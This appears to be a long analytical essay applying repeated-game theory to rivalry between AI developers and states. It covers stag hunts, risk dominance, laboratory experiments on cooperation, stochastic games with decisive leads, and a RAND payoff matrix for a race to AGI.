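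Neither of Rousseau's hunters can exploit the other. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever his partner does, so he gains nothing by misleading him. In the repeated dilemma, a side that plans to defect gets 14 if the other plays Grim and 10 if it doesn't. It therefore has a reason to promise cooperation falsely, and a promise alone should reassure its rival less than it would reassure a hunter. In games like this, a defector gains from the other's cooperation. Skyrms still counts them as stag hunts when that gain is small, and says that some people call this variant an assurance game.

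### Cooperation on whose terms

A stag hunt has one outcome that all the hunters consider best, but a repeated prisoner's dilemma has many efficient outcomes, where neither side can do better without making the other worse off. The sides may disagree about which of these to aim for.

In the forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* (2020), Abram Demski argues that most apparent prisoner's dilemmas are closer to stag hunts, since people usually meet again, have reputations, can sign contracts or know how the others think. He then compares them with two friends who want to meet at a pub. Alice prefers the Xavier and Bob the Yggdrasil, but each would much rather have company than go to their favourite pub alone. Meeting at either pub is an efficient equilibrium, yet the friends may miss each other because each holds out for a different one.

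The same thing can happen between two sides who both want to cooperate. Suppose A thinks it is entitled to defect in every third round, and will defect for ever if B does not put up with this. B can either tolerate those defections or treat any defection at all as a reason to retaliate for ever. A can also drop its demand and play ordinary Grim. With δ at 0.9, the totals come to:

| δ = 0.9 | B tolerates every third defection | B punishes any defection |
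|---|---|---|
| A defects every third round | 36.0, 21.0 | 16.3, 15.9 |
| A never defects first | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |

If A is sure to insist on its demand, B does better to give way and take 21 points. If B is sure to punish, A does better to drop the demand and take 30. When both stand firm, they cooperate for two rounds, and in the third A takes what it thinks it is owed. B retaliates in the fourth round, A answers in the fifth, and after that they defect for ever. Each gets about 16 points, although both began with a conditional strategy and B was patient enough to accept A's terms. Neither doubted that the other wanted to cooperate, but they disagreed about what cooperation required.

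Demski accepts that steady mutual cooperation is an obvious and fair choice in the textbook game, but argues that real rivals are not symmetrical, so what is fair is less clear. A reader's review below Demski's post tests the claim on five standard examples. In the Cold War arms race, the reviewer suggests, both sides wanted limits but had to settle which arsenal sizes and weapons to allow. Advertising fits worse, since the law generally forbids rival firms to collude and they can't discuss terms. This is one reader's judgement, but the arms race is a fair example of the difficulty of agreeing on terms, which AI developers would also face. If one developer is a year ahead, moving at an equal pace keeps it ahead, while pausing until the other catches up gives up that lead. Both could sincerely want to pace development and still reject each other's proposal.

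The folk theorem implies that this difficulty is general. Skyrms explains in his 2022 paper that Ken Binmore regards social life as one large bargaining game, because repetition gives it infinitely many efficient equilibria. Binmore sees morality as a way of choosing among them. People imagine themselves behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position, and ask which arrangement they would accept. Rivals who know their own positions may not agree to reason this way.

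Part of the problem is that Grim turns any misunderstanding about terms into permanent defection. Demski recommends more forgiving strategies, and points out that no player has a reason to punish a partner for cooperating more than requested. He also warns against accepting every deal that beats mutual defection, because a player known to do that will get poor deals. Players with different standards of fairness can refuse part of an unfair deal without ending all cooperation. They still lose something by disagreeing, but they lose less when their standards are closer.

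### What the small matrix is good for

These objections show that the matrix of Grim and Always Defect represents the whole repeated game poorly. It is better suited to testing whether two sides who are not yet cooperating have any reason to begin.

No conditional strategy can sustain steady cooperation when Grim can't. So if the matrix is still a prisoner's dilemma, steady cooperation can't be sustained, however confident each side is in the other, unless the payoffs or the players' patience change. If the matrix is a stag hunt, at least one strategy makes steady cooperation an equilibrium, and what A should do depends on what it expects of B. The infinitely many other plans don't change either result, but they affect which strategy will work best, how the sides divide the gains and how long the arrangement will last.

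The defence works best where both sides can see what the cooperative plan is. If they can't, even starting to cooperate means accepting somebody's terms, so Demski's problem arises in the first round, and each side needs assurance about the other's terms as well as its goodwill.

The matrix also doesn't show that a failed attempt to cooperate can lose less in the repeated game than in a stag hunt. A hunter whose partner never comes loses the whole hunt, but a Grim player who meets a defector loses only one round, because it defects from then on. At a δ of 0.9, that reduces its total from 10 to 9. Demski compares this with a stag hunt in which a hunter can switch to hunting rabbit if his partner fails to appear. This advantage depends on the player surviving the first loss with the means to respond.

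### Changing the payoffs of a single round

Repetition is only one way to get an assurance game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another, which is to change the dilemma's payoffs so that R exceeds T. Each side then prefers cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting one, even if they meet only once.

The physical situation can be enough to create a stag hunt. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, imagines two men in a rowing boat with a hot dinner waiting across the lake. When they sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, each will row whatever the other does, because he wants his dinner. When they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles, so each wants to row only if the other does. This second arrangement is a stag hunt even if the men never share a boat again.

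Taylor thinks that many collective action problems already have payoffs like these. A farmer may be unable to build useful flood defences alone, but willing to work on them if enough other farmers do. Taylor assumes a prisoner's dilemma in every round of his repeated game to test cooperation in the worst case, which he doubts is typical.

A treaty or a sanction can change the payoffs too, but the result depends on which defectors it penalizes. With Axelrod's values, suppose an outside authority fines a side 2.5 points only if it defects alone. T falls from 5 to 2.5, below the 3 points for mutual cooperation, while mutual defection still gives each side 1, so the game becomes a stag hunt. If the authority also fines each side 2.5 points when both defect, mutual defection gives each side −1.5, and a side does better to cooperate even when the other defects. Cooperation is then dominant, so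 neither side needs assurance that the other will cooperate.

A smaller fine of 1.5 points on every defector produces a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield. If B cooperates, A gets 3.5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so it still prefers to defect. But if B defects, A gets −0.5 by defecting too and 0 by cooperating, so it prefers to cooperate. A half-strength sanction would therefore not bring the parties halfway to mutual trust, and it might reward whichever of them could more convincingly threaten to defect.

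*Assuring Cooperation* (2010) argues that in the real world all the standard solutions to prisoner's dilemmas lead to assurance games, where cooperation is still hard to coordinate. "All" seems too strong, since an outside authority can sometimes make cooperation the dominant strategy, as in the example of the fines. The claim fits better where no such authority exists, as between rival states.

Whether an assurance game comes from repetition or from the payoffs of a single round matters most when the future is in doubt. If δ falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the game of Grim and Always Defect becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. If a lone defector pays the fine of 2.5 at once, the game is a stag hunt at either value of δ, even in the last round. A loss that racing brings on the racer itself, such as a disaster that both sides share, has the same effect.

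Many real sanctions combine delayed retaliation with immediate penalties. If one AI developer breaks a pacing agreement and the other responds a year later by racing too, that is retaliation, even if a treaty calls it a penalty, and it deters the first developer only as far as that developer cares about what happens after that year. If a chip supplier instead stopped deliveries on the day of the breach, the harm would fall in the current round, and the developer would have to count it in full even if it expected that no one could punish it a year later.

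## Whether players trust each other enough to cooperate

When δ is high enough to make the choice between Grim and Always Defect a stag hunt, A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to play Grim. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4 and 3, a hunter had to be 75 percent sure that his partner would hunt stag. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the required confidence can be much lower, but it rises as δ falls.

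### How sure a player must be

With Axelrod's payoffs and a δ of 0.9, A gains 16 points by playing Grim instead of Always Defect if B plays Grim (30 against 14), but loses one point if B always defects (9 against 10). If p is the probability A assigns to B playing Grim, Grim is the better choice when 16p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/17 (about 6 percent), so A should try cooperating even if it thinks B will very probably defect.

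The possible loss is P − S, or one point, at every δ. The possible gain, G, depends on how much the later rounds count:

G = [R − (1 − δ)T − δP]/(1 − δ).

The required confidence is (P − S)/(P − S + G), which with Axelrod's payoffs comes to (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| δ | Expected rounds, if players are perfectly patient | Gain from Grim if the other plays Grim | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 16 | 6% |
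| 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 2.2 | 0.44 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in every row of this table. But a player who thinks its rival has a one in three chance of cooperating should play Grim at a δ of 0.75 and defect at 0.6. So as δ falls, distrust can prevent cooperation well before cooperation stops being an equilibrium.

The formula also gives the lowest δ at which a given level of trust justifies cooperation. A player with confidence p should play Grim as long as δ is at least (1 + p)/(1 + 3p). A player who is 90 percent sure of its rival can keep cooperating until δ falls below about 0.51. One who is only 10 percent sure should stop once δ falls below about 0.85, when the game still has more than six rounds to run on average.

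B makes the same calculation about A. If both learn that the future has become shorter, each knows that the other now needs more confidence to cooperate, and so has a reason to be less confident that the other will.

### Risk dominance

The loss that a cooperator risks in this way is called strategic risk. One way to judge whether it is too high is the concept of risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in 1988. In a symmetric game with two strategies, the risk-dominant strategy is the one that does better against an opponent who is equally likely to play either. Grim passes this test when the possible gain is at least as large as the possible loss:

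[R − (1 − δ)T − δP]/(1 − δ) ≥ P − S.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives δ(T − S) ≥ T + P − S − R, and therefore

δ ≥ (T + P − S − R)/(T − S).

With Axelrod's payoffs, this threshold is 0.6, while mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at 0.5. Between the two values, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect should defect.

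The threshold for an equilibrium, (T − R)/(T − P), does not contain S, so economists who used it to study cartels ignored what a firm gets when its partner cheats. Spagnolo and Blonski (2003), in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, objected to this and showed that cooperation is often an equilibrium even though defection is risk dominant. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived a stricter threshold for δ from axioms about how players choose between equilibria. They also ran an experiment in which they changed the payoffs so that the old and new thresholds gave different predictions, and cooperation changed as the new one predicted. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, derived the same threshold from a measure of how risky cooperation is. Their theory predicts that players can be more forgiving when cooperation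 is less risky.

Lowering S from 0 to −5 would leave the equilibrium threshold at 0.5 but raise the risk-dominance threshold to 0.8. At a δ of 0.75, the confidence a player needs that the other will cooperate would rise from 20 to 60 percent. The worse an AI developer expects its position to be if it paces alone, the more it has to trust its rival, even if it is no more tempted to race and expects the future to be just as long.

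Even odds are only a benchmark, since the theory doesn't require rivals to start from them. Two states may be far more confident in each other if they have kept several agreements, or far less if they have just broken one. Experiments can measure how confident people are in practice and how they act on that confidence.

### Repeating a game in the laboratory

Experimenters can control the chance of another round, but not how much students care about payments ten years away. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the usual method in 1978. After each round, a random draw decides whether the game continues, and the subjects know the probability. A session lasts about an hour, so impatience hardly matters and δ is the probability that the game continues. Subjects seem to understand this. When Pedro Dal Bó asked how many rounds they expected at a δ of 0.5 and 0.75, their answers averaged 1.96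 and 3.81, close to the correct answers of 2 and 4.

The first experiments found only a modest effect. In Roth and Murnighan's experiment, 19 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round when δ was 0.105, and 36 percent did when it was 0.895. But the subjects played only one repeated game in each condition, against a programmed opponent, so they had little chance to learn.

In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 later papers, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects who each played at least seven games. They used a statistical model of these data to estimate how people would play with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs. Increasing δ from 0.105 to 0.895 would raise cooperation in the opening round from 49 to 62 percent in people's first game, and from 20 to 81 percent by their fifteenth. So with experience, people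 learn to defect when the future is short as well as to cooperate when it is long.

### When an equilibrium is not enough

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) tested whether experienced players cooperate whenever cooperation is an equilibrium. The subjects were 266 New York University undergraduates, who earned $25.95 on average. Each played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a new partner chosen at random by the computer for each game. In every treatment, T was 50 points, P was 25 and S was 12. The experimenters varied R and δ, which gave six treatments with very different levels of strategic risk. The table shows how many subjects cooperated in the first round of a game.

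| δ | R | Required confidence | Cooperation in the first game | Cooperation over all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | Defection always better | 34% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

Cooperation is an equilibrium in every treatment except the one in the top row. In the other five, the cooperation rate over all games ranges from 19 to 85 percent and is generally higher where players need less confidence in each other. This pattern is much weaker in the first game.

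In the two treatments where cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant, the cooperation rate fell from 31 percent early in the sessions to 22 percent later. Where cooperation is risk dominant, the rate rose from 47 to 71 percent. But in three of those nine sessions, fewer subjects cooperated in the last game than in the first. Only the treatment in the bottom row produced high cooperation in every session.

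The survey's pooled data support this. In the seventh game, 14 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round when cooperation was not an equilibrium, and 49 percent did when it was. Even when it was risk dominant, only 56 percent did. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that when cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperate about as little as in a one-shot game. Papers they co-wrote supplied 73 percent of the subjects, but they found that their main results also hold in other researchers' data.

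Players cooperate more when the future is longer, but it may have to be very long before most of them do. The pooled data include games with the same payoffs as the R = 32 treatments above, played at four values of δ. In the seventh game, 15 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round at a δ of 0.5, 20 percent at 0.75, 30 percent at 0.9 and 60 percent at 0.95. At 0.9, most subjects defected even though a player needs to be only about 22 percent sure that the other will cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile.

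The loss from cooperating alone matters separately. Four treatments in the survey have a δ of 0.75 and the same temptation to defect as Axelrod's game, so the equilibrium threshold is 0.5 in each. They differ only in S, which the table gives on Axelrod's scale (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1).

| S | Required confidence | Cooperation in the first round of the seventh game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 59% |
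| 0 | 20% | 54% |
| −1 | 33% | 40% |
| −15 | 80% | 0% |

The last row comes from only 20 subjects, and different laboratories ran the treatments, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But if only the equilibrium threshold mattered, we would not expect cooperation to fall as S gets worse.

The row with S = 0 is Axelrod's game. Subjects needed to be only 20 percent sure of meeting a cooperative partner for cooperating to be worthwhile, and 54 percent cooperated. If the cooperators were playing something like Grim, the defectors would have earned more on average by cooperating. Risk dominance therefore seems to identify where cooperation has a chance, but it overestimates how many people will cooperate.

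All these calculations assume that people choose between something like Grim and Always Defect. In the survey, Always Defect, Grim and tit-for-tat together account for most of the strategies in 15 of 17 treatments. Replacing Grim with tit-for-tat would not change the required confidence, because both lose only the first round to a player who always defects.

Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, agrees that the threshold of Blonski and colleagues predicts when subjects cooperate, but thinks subjects play "Semi-Grim", meaning they cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and otherwise choose at random. In response, the survey reports that five simple, non-random strategies exactly match 84 percent of play by experienced subjects in games of more than one round. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because a pair that cooperates throughout fits both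 accounts. The accounts differ over what players do after one side defects alone, which is also what would matter most after a breach of a pacing agreement.

### How expectations form

Subjects carry their expectations from one game to the next. In the pooled data, a subject whose last partner began by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next game, although the next partner was usually someone else. Subjects were also about six points more likely to cooperate after a game of 15 rounds than after one of five, even though the length of one game doesn't predict the length of the next. A few early games can therefore lead two groups with the same payoffs and the same δ to very different rates of cooperation.

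Talking can change expectations faster. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) had 132 students play five repeated games each at a δ of 0.75, with a new partner in every game. Some pairs could chat freely for 60 seconds before the first round, though nothing they agreed was binding. Andres also set S at either 70 or 0 points, with T at 100, R at 90 and P at 80. These payoffs match the last two rows of the previous table, so the required confidence is 33 percent when S is 70 and 80 percent when S is 0. In the first and fifth games, he asked the students how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate in the first round.

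| Treatment | Required confidence | Average belief, first and fifth game | Cooperation, first and fifth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild loss, no chat | 33% | 55%, 41% | 53%, 53% |
| Mild loss, chat | 33% | 82%, 82% | 90%, 100% |
| Severe loss, no chat | 80% | 35%, 16% | 36%, 19% |
| Severe loss, chat | 80% | 85%, 69% | 87%, 70% |

A minute of chat made subjects far more confident in each other, even though defectors had a reason to make false promises, and cooperation rose with that confidence. When the loss was severe, the effect partly wore off. Average confidence started just above the required 80 percent but had fallen below it by the fifth game, and cooperation fell too. These parallel changes suggest that confidence affected cooperation, but Andres did not pay subjects for accurate answers, and they answered just after making their own choice, so some may have been justifying what they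 had done.

Communication seems to help players overcome distrust but not the temptation to defect. Andres cites parallel work by Marta Boczoń and colleagues, who found that the benefit of communication disappears once defection is the only equilibrium.

### More than two players

Cooperation is easier with two players than with more. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, had subjects play in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. They kept the payoffs for four outcomes (everyone cooperates, everyone defects, one player defects alone, one player cooperates alone) the same at every group size, so the lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium was also the same. Subjects could change their choice at any moment, and the games ended at random after an average of 60 seconds. Larger groups cooperated less, which Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute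 to greater strategic uncertainty.

The more players there are, the less sure each can be that all the others will cooperate. Suppose a player thinks each rival has a 90 percent chance of cooperating and that rivals decide independently. The chance that all eight rivals in a group of nine cooperate is then only 43 percent. If a single defector could bring down an agreement, one among several AI developers would therefore need more trust in each member than one between two.

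In further sessions, the players could choose any level of cooperation between the two extremes. This greatly reduced cooperation, although it could have let them build trust gradually at low risk. Martínez-Martínez and Normann suggest that the intermediate levels led conflicts to escalate. Axelrod's advice to split a treaty into small steps could run into the same problem if the parties can do slightly less than they promised at each step. The problem should be less likely if each side must either take a step in full or refuse it.

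### Games with a known end

In games with a known last round, people often cooperate at the start and stop near the end, despite the logic of backward induction. Dal Bó and Fréchette, citing work by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, call this late collapse a hallmark of games with a fixed length.

It is less clear whether a fixed end also reduces cooperation in earlier rounds. In 2005, Dal Bó compared prisoner's dilemmas of fixed and random length with the same expected number of rounds, and found significantly more cooperation when the length was random. Lugovskyy and colleagues made a similar comparison in a game where players contribute to a common fund. Contributions were no higher overall with a random end, although they fell more between the first and last rounds when the end was fixed. Bigoni and colleagues found more cooperation with a fixed end than with a random one when players could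 react to each other almost instantly. One possible reason is that a player gains little by defecting before the very end if the other player can respond within a fraction of a second.

### Language models

Language models differ in how they respond to a shorter future. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered them in tournaments with Axelrod's payoffs, against each other and ten programmed strategies, including Grim and tit-for-tat. The prompts stated the payoffs and the probability that the game would end after each round, which was 10, 25 or 75 percent depending on the tournament (a δ of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25). As that probability rose, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85, 77 and 2 percent of its moves. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88, 87 and 96 percent, although defection is the only equilibrium at a δ of 0.25. They ran each tournament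 only once, with small models that newer ones have since replaced, and the rates also depend on which opponents survived from one phase of a tournament to the next. The results are therefore better evidence that models can differ than of how any current model would play.

### From students to states and firms

The direction of these effects probably carries over to states and firms better than the exact rates do. States and firms have the same reason as students to cooperate less when the future is shorter or when they would lose more by cooperating alone. But we can't infer from the 54 percent in Axelrod's game that two states with similar payoffs would cooperate about half the time.

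One reason for caution is that the stakes in the 2011 experiment were small. A point was worth $0.006, so a subject who cooperated with a defector lost about eight cents compared with mutual defection. A state that paced while its rival raced might fear for its security. If the loss from pacing alone is very large compared with the gains from joint pacing, the treatments with a severe loss are the better guide to how states would act. Those treatments had the least cooperation when the players could not talk.

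Experience may matter even more. The clearest results come from people who had already played the same game several times with new partners and could learn from their mistakes. Rival AI developers have only one such game to play, so their position is more like that of subjects in their first game. In those first games, behaviour depended much less on how long the game was likely to last and on how confident players needed to be that their partner would cooperate. On the other hand, states and firms can talk for years, hire experts and study how well their rivals have kept earlier agreements, none of which the anonymous students could do.

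Players in the laboratory also face an easier situation than real rivals in some ways. In most of these experiments, each player knew the payoffs and δ exactly and saw every move the other made. The chance of another round stayed the same whatever the players did. A student who defected could earn more in that round but could not force the other player out of the game or take away their means to retaliate.

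## What changes when one side can win for good

A decisive lead in AI might leave the other side unable to retaliate. The argument that this prospect brings back the one-round incentive to defect has five premises:

1. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate only because each can retaliate later.
2. A decisive lead would end the loser's ability to retaliate.
3. Racing raises a side's chance of getting that lead.
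4. No loss that both sides would share outweighs the prize.
5. The rival cannot detect racing and respond in time.

People usually put the argument more briefly. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarizes it as the claim that if we don't build artificial general intelligence (AGI), "they" will, and that this would be worse, then disputes it. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* relies on premise 4. It argues that in a strict winner-takes-all contest, states will race even if catastrophe is probable, because they think certain defeat is worse. It borrows the phrase "suicide region", which is also the title of Tan's formal version of the argument. Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up investment in such a risky technology, when standard investment theory says that uncertainty should make them wait. His answer is that they are in a pre-emption game,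 in which a side that waits risks letting its rival move first.

The five premises leave out the size of the prize and how much racing improves the odds of winning it, and the conclusion depends on both. Models can help with these questions and with premises 1 and 3. Premises 2, 4 and 5 depend more on facts about AI and the people competing over it. James Fearon and Karl Mueller, for example, disagree about premise 2 in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Fearon argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, and Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders may act on a false belief that it will.

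### Whether cooperation depends on retaliation

In a prisoner's dilemma, if A's choice today has no effect on later rounds, defecting raises A's payoff now without lowering it later. So A can cooperate in equilibrium only if what happens later depends on what A does today. To that extent, premise 1 is correct.

This argument has two limits. First, it applies only if each round is a prisoner's dilemma, and an immediate penalty for a breach can change that. Second, if A betrays B, an ally of B, a chip supplier or a third state could retaliate instead of B. A lead over B therefore removes the threat only if it also protects A from everyone else who is willing to act.

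The folk theorem assumes that players can retaliate and that they face the same stage game in every round. An AI race is better described as a stochastic game, in which the payoffs depend on a "state" of the world that the players' moves can change, such as the size of one side's lead. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, extended the folk theorem to many such games and argued that for very patient players they are much like ordinary repeated games.

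Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009) explain in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* that the extension requires that no single player can make a change irreversible. Whatever one player does, the others must be able to give every state some chance of recurring. The current state then has little effect on the distant future, which is what very patient players mostly care about. Their example is a model in which firms gain know-how when they make a sale and lose it through "organizational forgetting", so a firm that gets far ahead can always slip back.

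A lead in AI that rivals can wear down over a few years would meet this condition, even if it were very large. A decisive lead would not, because it is what game theorists call an absorbing state, one that the game never leaves. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-shot game can be described as the first round of a stochastic game with two states, one of them absorbing. Irreversibility also allows kinds of backward induction that have no real counterpart in an infinitely repeated game.

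The speed of change matters as well as its direction. In *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, Pęski and Wiseman (2015) shorten the rounds but hold fixed how much players discount each unit of time and how often the state changes per unit of time. Players then have many chances to respond before the balance is likely to shift, whereas Dutta's players are patient enough to wait through many shifts. Frequent inspections would bring AI rivals closer to Pęski and Wiseman's case if the inspections could detect violations.

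When one side can win for good, Dutta's theorem no longer guarantees cooperation, but cooperation may still be possible. We have to work out the conditions for it from the payoffs.

### A toy model of a decisive lead

A decisive lead could affect a repeated game in three ways. The game may end for both sides, the defector may gain a lasting prize, and the side that lost may be unable to punish the defection. These effects are different, but they are easy to confuse because each seems to shorten the shadow of the future.

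If the game may end for both sides whatever they do, δ falls and nothing else changes. With Axelrod's payoffs and a δ of 0.9, adding a one in ten chance after each round that an outside event ends the game lowers δ to 0.81. Grim trigger still sustains cooperation, but the confidence that A needs in B rises from 6 to 13 percent.

The other two effects require a new model. This toy model uses made-up numbers to show how the quantities interact, not to estimate anything about AI. Both sides play grim trigger. If A defects while B is cooperating, A has a probability w of gaining a decisive lead before B can respond. A then gets G in every later round and B gets L, the loser's payoff. If the attempt fails, B retaliates and both defect forever, as before. Neither side can gain a decisive lead while both cooperate or while both defect.

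A defector gets T now. In each later round it can expect wG + (1 − w)P, since it gets G if it won and P if it didn't. In average payoffs per round, cooperation is an equilibrium when

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[wG + (1 − w)P].

When w is zero, this is the ordinary condition for grim trigger. For higher values of G, we can solve it for the largest w that still allows cooperation.

| Winner's payoff per round (G) | Largest w at δ = 0.6 | Largest w at δ = 0.9 | Limit as δ approaches 1 |
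|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 89% | 100% |
| 5 | 17% | 44% | 50% |
| 11 | 7% | 18% | 20% |
| 21 | 3% | 9% | 10% |

In the top row, the winner gets 3 a round, the same as from mutual cooperation, so the only benefit of winning is escape from punishment. The chance of escape weakens the threat, because B can now punish only some of the time, but enough patience makes up for this as long as w is below one.

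When G is larger than R, patience helps sustain cooperation only up to a point. As δ approaches one, the two points that A gains by defecting in the first round stop mattering, and A compares 3 points a round for ever with a gamble that yields either G or 1 point a round for ever. The gamble is better whenever w exceeds (R − P)/(G − P). With G at 21, A will defect if it has more than a 10 percent chance of winning for good, however much it cares about the future.

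Above that limit, caring more about the future can make defecting more attractive. If w is 15 percent and G is 21, a defector can expect 4 points in each later round. Defecting is then worth 3 points more in total than cooperating at a δ of 0.5, 11 more at 0.9, and 101 more at 0.99.

The claim that a decisive lead removes the shadow of the future is therefore only partly right. It is exact in one case, when the winner keeps getting T and the loser keeps getting S in every later round. A chance w of victory then has the same effect on both players' reasoning as reducing δ to δ(1 − w). With w at 20 percent, a δ of 0.9 works like one of 0.72. If the prize is bigger than T, the later rounds count as much as ever, but they give A a stronger reason to defect.

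#### The loser's payoff

Like S in the ordinary grim-trigger condition, L does not affect whether cooperation is an equilibrium, but it does affect how much confidence each side needs in the other. With w at 20 percent, G at 5 and L at 0, the choice between Grim and Always Defect looks like this:

| δ = 0.9, w = 0.2 | B plays Grim | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Grim | 30, 30 | 7.2, 21.2 |
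| A always defects | 21.2, 7.2 | 10, 10 |

This is still a stag hunt, but A now gains 8.8 points by playing Grim against Grim, down from 16, and loses 2.8 by playing Grim against a defector, up from 1. To play Grim, A must now be at least 24 percent confident that B will too, up from 6 percent. If defeat left the loser with 1 point a round, as mutual defection does, A would need only 10 percent confidence. Most of the increase therefore comes from A's fear of defeat rather than its desire to win.

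It is also odd to model a race with a large prize and a mild defeat. If G is 21 and L is 0, a coin toss for permanent dominance is worth 10.5 points a round to each side, against 3 for mutual cooperation. Both would rather toss the coin, so they hardly face a dilemma. For joint pacing to be at least as good as the coin toss, L must be −15 or lower. If L is −15 and w is only 5 percent, cooperation is still an equilibrium at a δ of 0.9, but each side needs to be 54 percent sure that the other will cooperate. I suspect that many real rivals who could reach a pacing agreement in theory would not be that sure of each other.

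### When a longer future makes conflict more likely

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, reached a similar result using a model of conflict over time. In their model, caring more about the future can harm cooperation. Waste increases with how much the two sides value the future, how fast their resources could grow, how much they start with and how effective conflict is. The growth rates are the most relevant to AI, because hopes of very fast growth are a large part of why an early lead looks valuable.

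*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) traces the idea to Fearon's 1995 work on why states fight and to models Robert Powell published in 1993 and 2006. In Fearon's account of shifting power, a state that expects to become weaker may attack now because its rival can't credibly promise to be generous later.

An example shows why a bribe may not prevent this. Two states, A and B, share something worth 100 a year, and with δ at 0.9 the whole stream is worth 1,000. A war would give all of it to the winner for good and cost each side 100. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today but will have only a 40 percent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 600 − 100 = 500 to A. If A waits, B can offer it at most all of this year's 100. Next year B will only have to offer A what A could get by fighting then, which is 400 − 100 = 300, or 270 at today's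 value. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100 + 270 = 370 to A, less than the 500 from fighting now, so A attacks.

If A's chances fell only to 55 percent, waiting could be worth up to 505, and B could just about keep the peace. If δ were 0.5, the stream would be worth 200 and war would bring A only 20, so B could easily buy A off. War comes from a fast shift in power between states that care about the future. In an AI race, the state that expects to be left behind has this motive, and it might sabotage its rival's data centres as well as race.

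McBride and Skaperdas give a reason to fight even when the two sides are equal and neither is in decline. In their model, both sides must spend resources on arms in every round to keep their share of a prize. A fight destroys part of the prize but eliminates the loser, so the winner keeps all that remains and no longer needs arms. Fighting therefore brings an immediate loss but, for the winner, a gain in every later round.

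They tested this on students at the University of California, Los Angeles, with neutral wording. The prize was 100 points a round, and each player paid a fee of 30. If both chose to split the prize, each kept 20 points in every round. If either chose to "flip", the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later one, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing after that. On average, a flip earned a player 5 points in the first round, 15 fewer than a split, and 50 in each later round, 30 more. Flipping was the better choice on average if the chance of another round was above one third.

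The students played with chances of 0, 50 and 75 percent, and flipped far more often at 50 and 75 percent than at 0. The difference was highly statistically significant and appeared in all three sessions. The rate of flipping changed clearly between 50 and 75 percent in only one session, and McBride and Skaperdas think this may reflect how much risk the students in that session would accept.

The experiment confirms that people see the value of winning for good, but it is a weaker test of whether that value would break up a cooperative arrangement. The students made one choice per game, and a split in the first round bound both players afterwards, so neither could threaten the other. A flip also ended the fees, so both players gained from it on average when the future was long. Joint pacing would resemble the split only if each side had to keep paying for the capacity to race in case the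 other cheated. They may well have to, which would give each side another reason to want the contest over.

### One round of the race to AGI

The fullest application of these ideas to AI is RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). It defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all tasks that matter to the economy or the military. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk, and exactly one of them develops AGI.

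The first country to build AGI receives A, and the other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because AGI will spread. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives, where c represents the added danger of misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

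A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average, and the country accelerates if that is more than c. If A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10, the average gain is 16, so the country accelerates.

| One round | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

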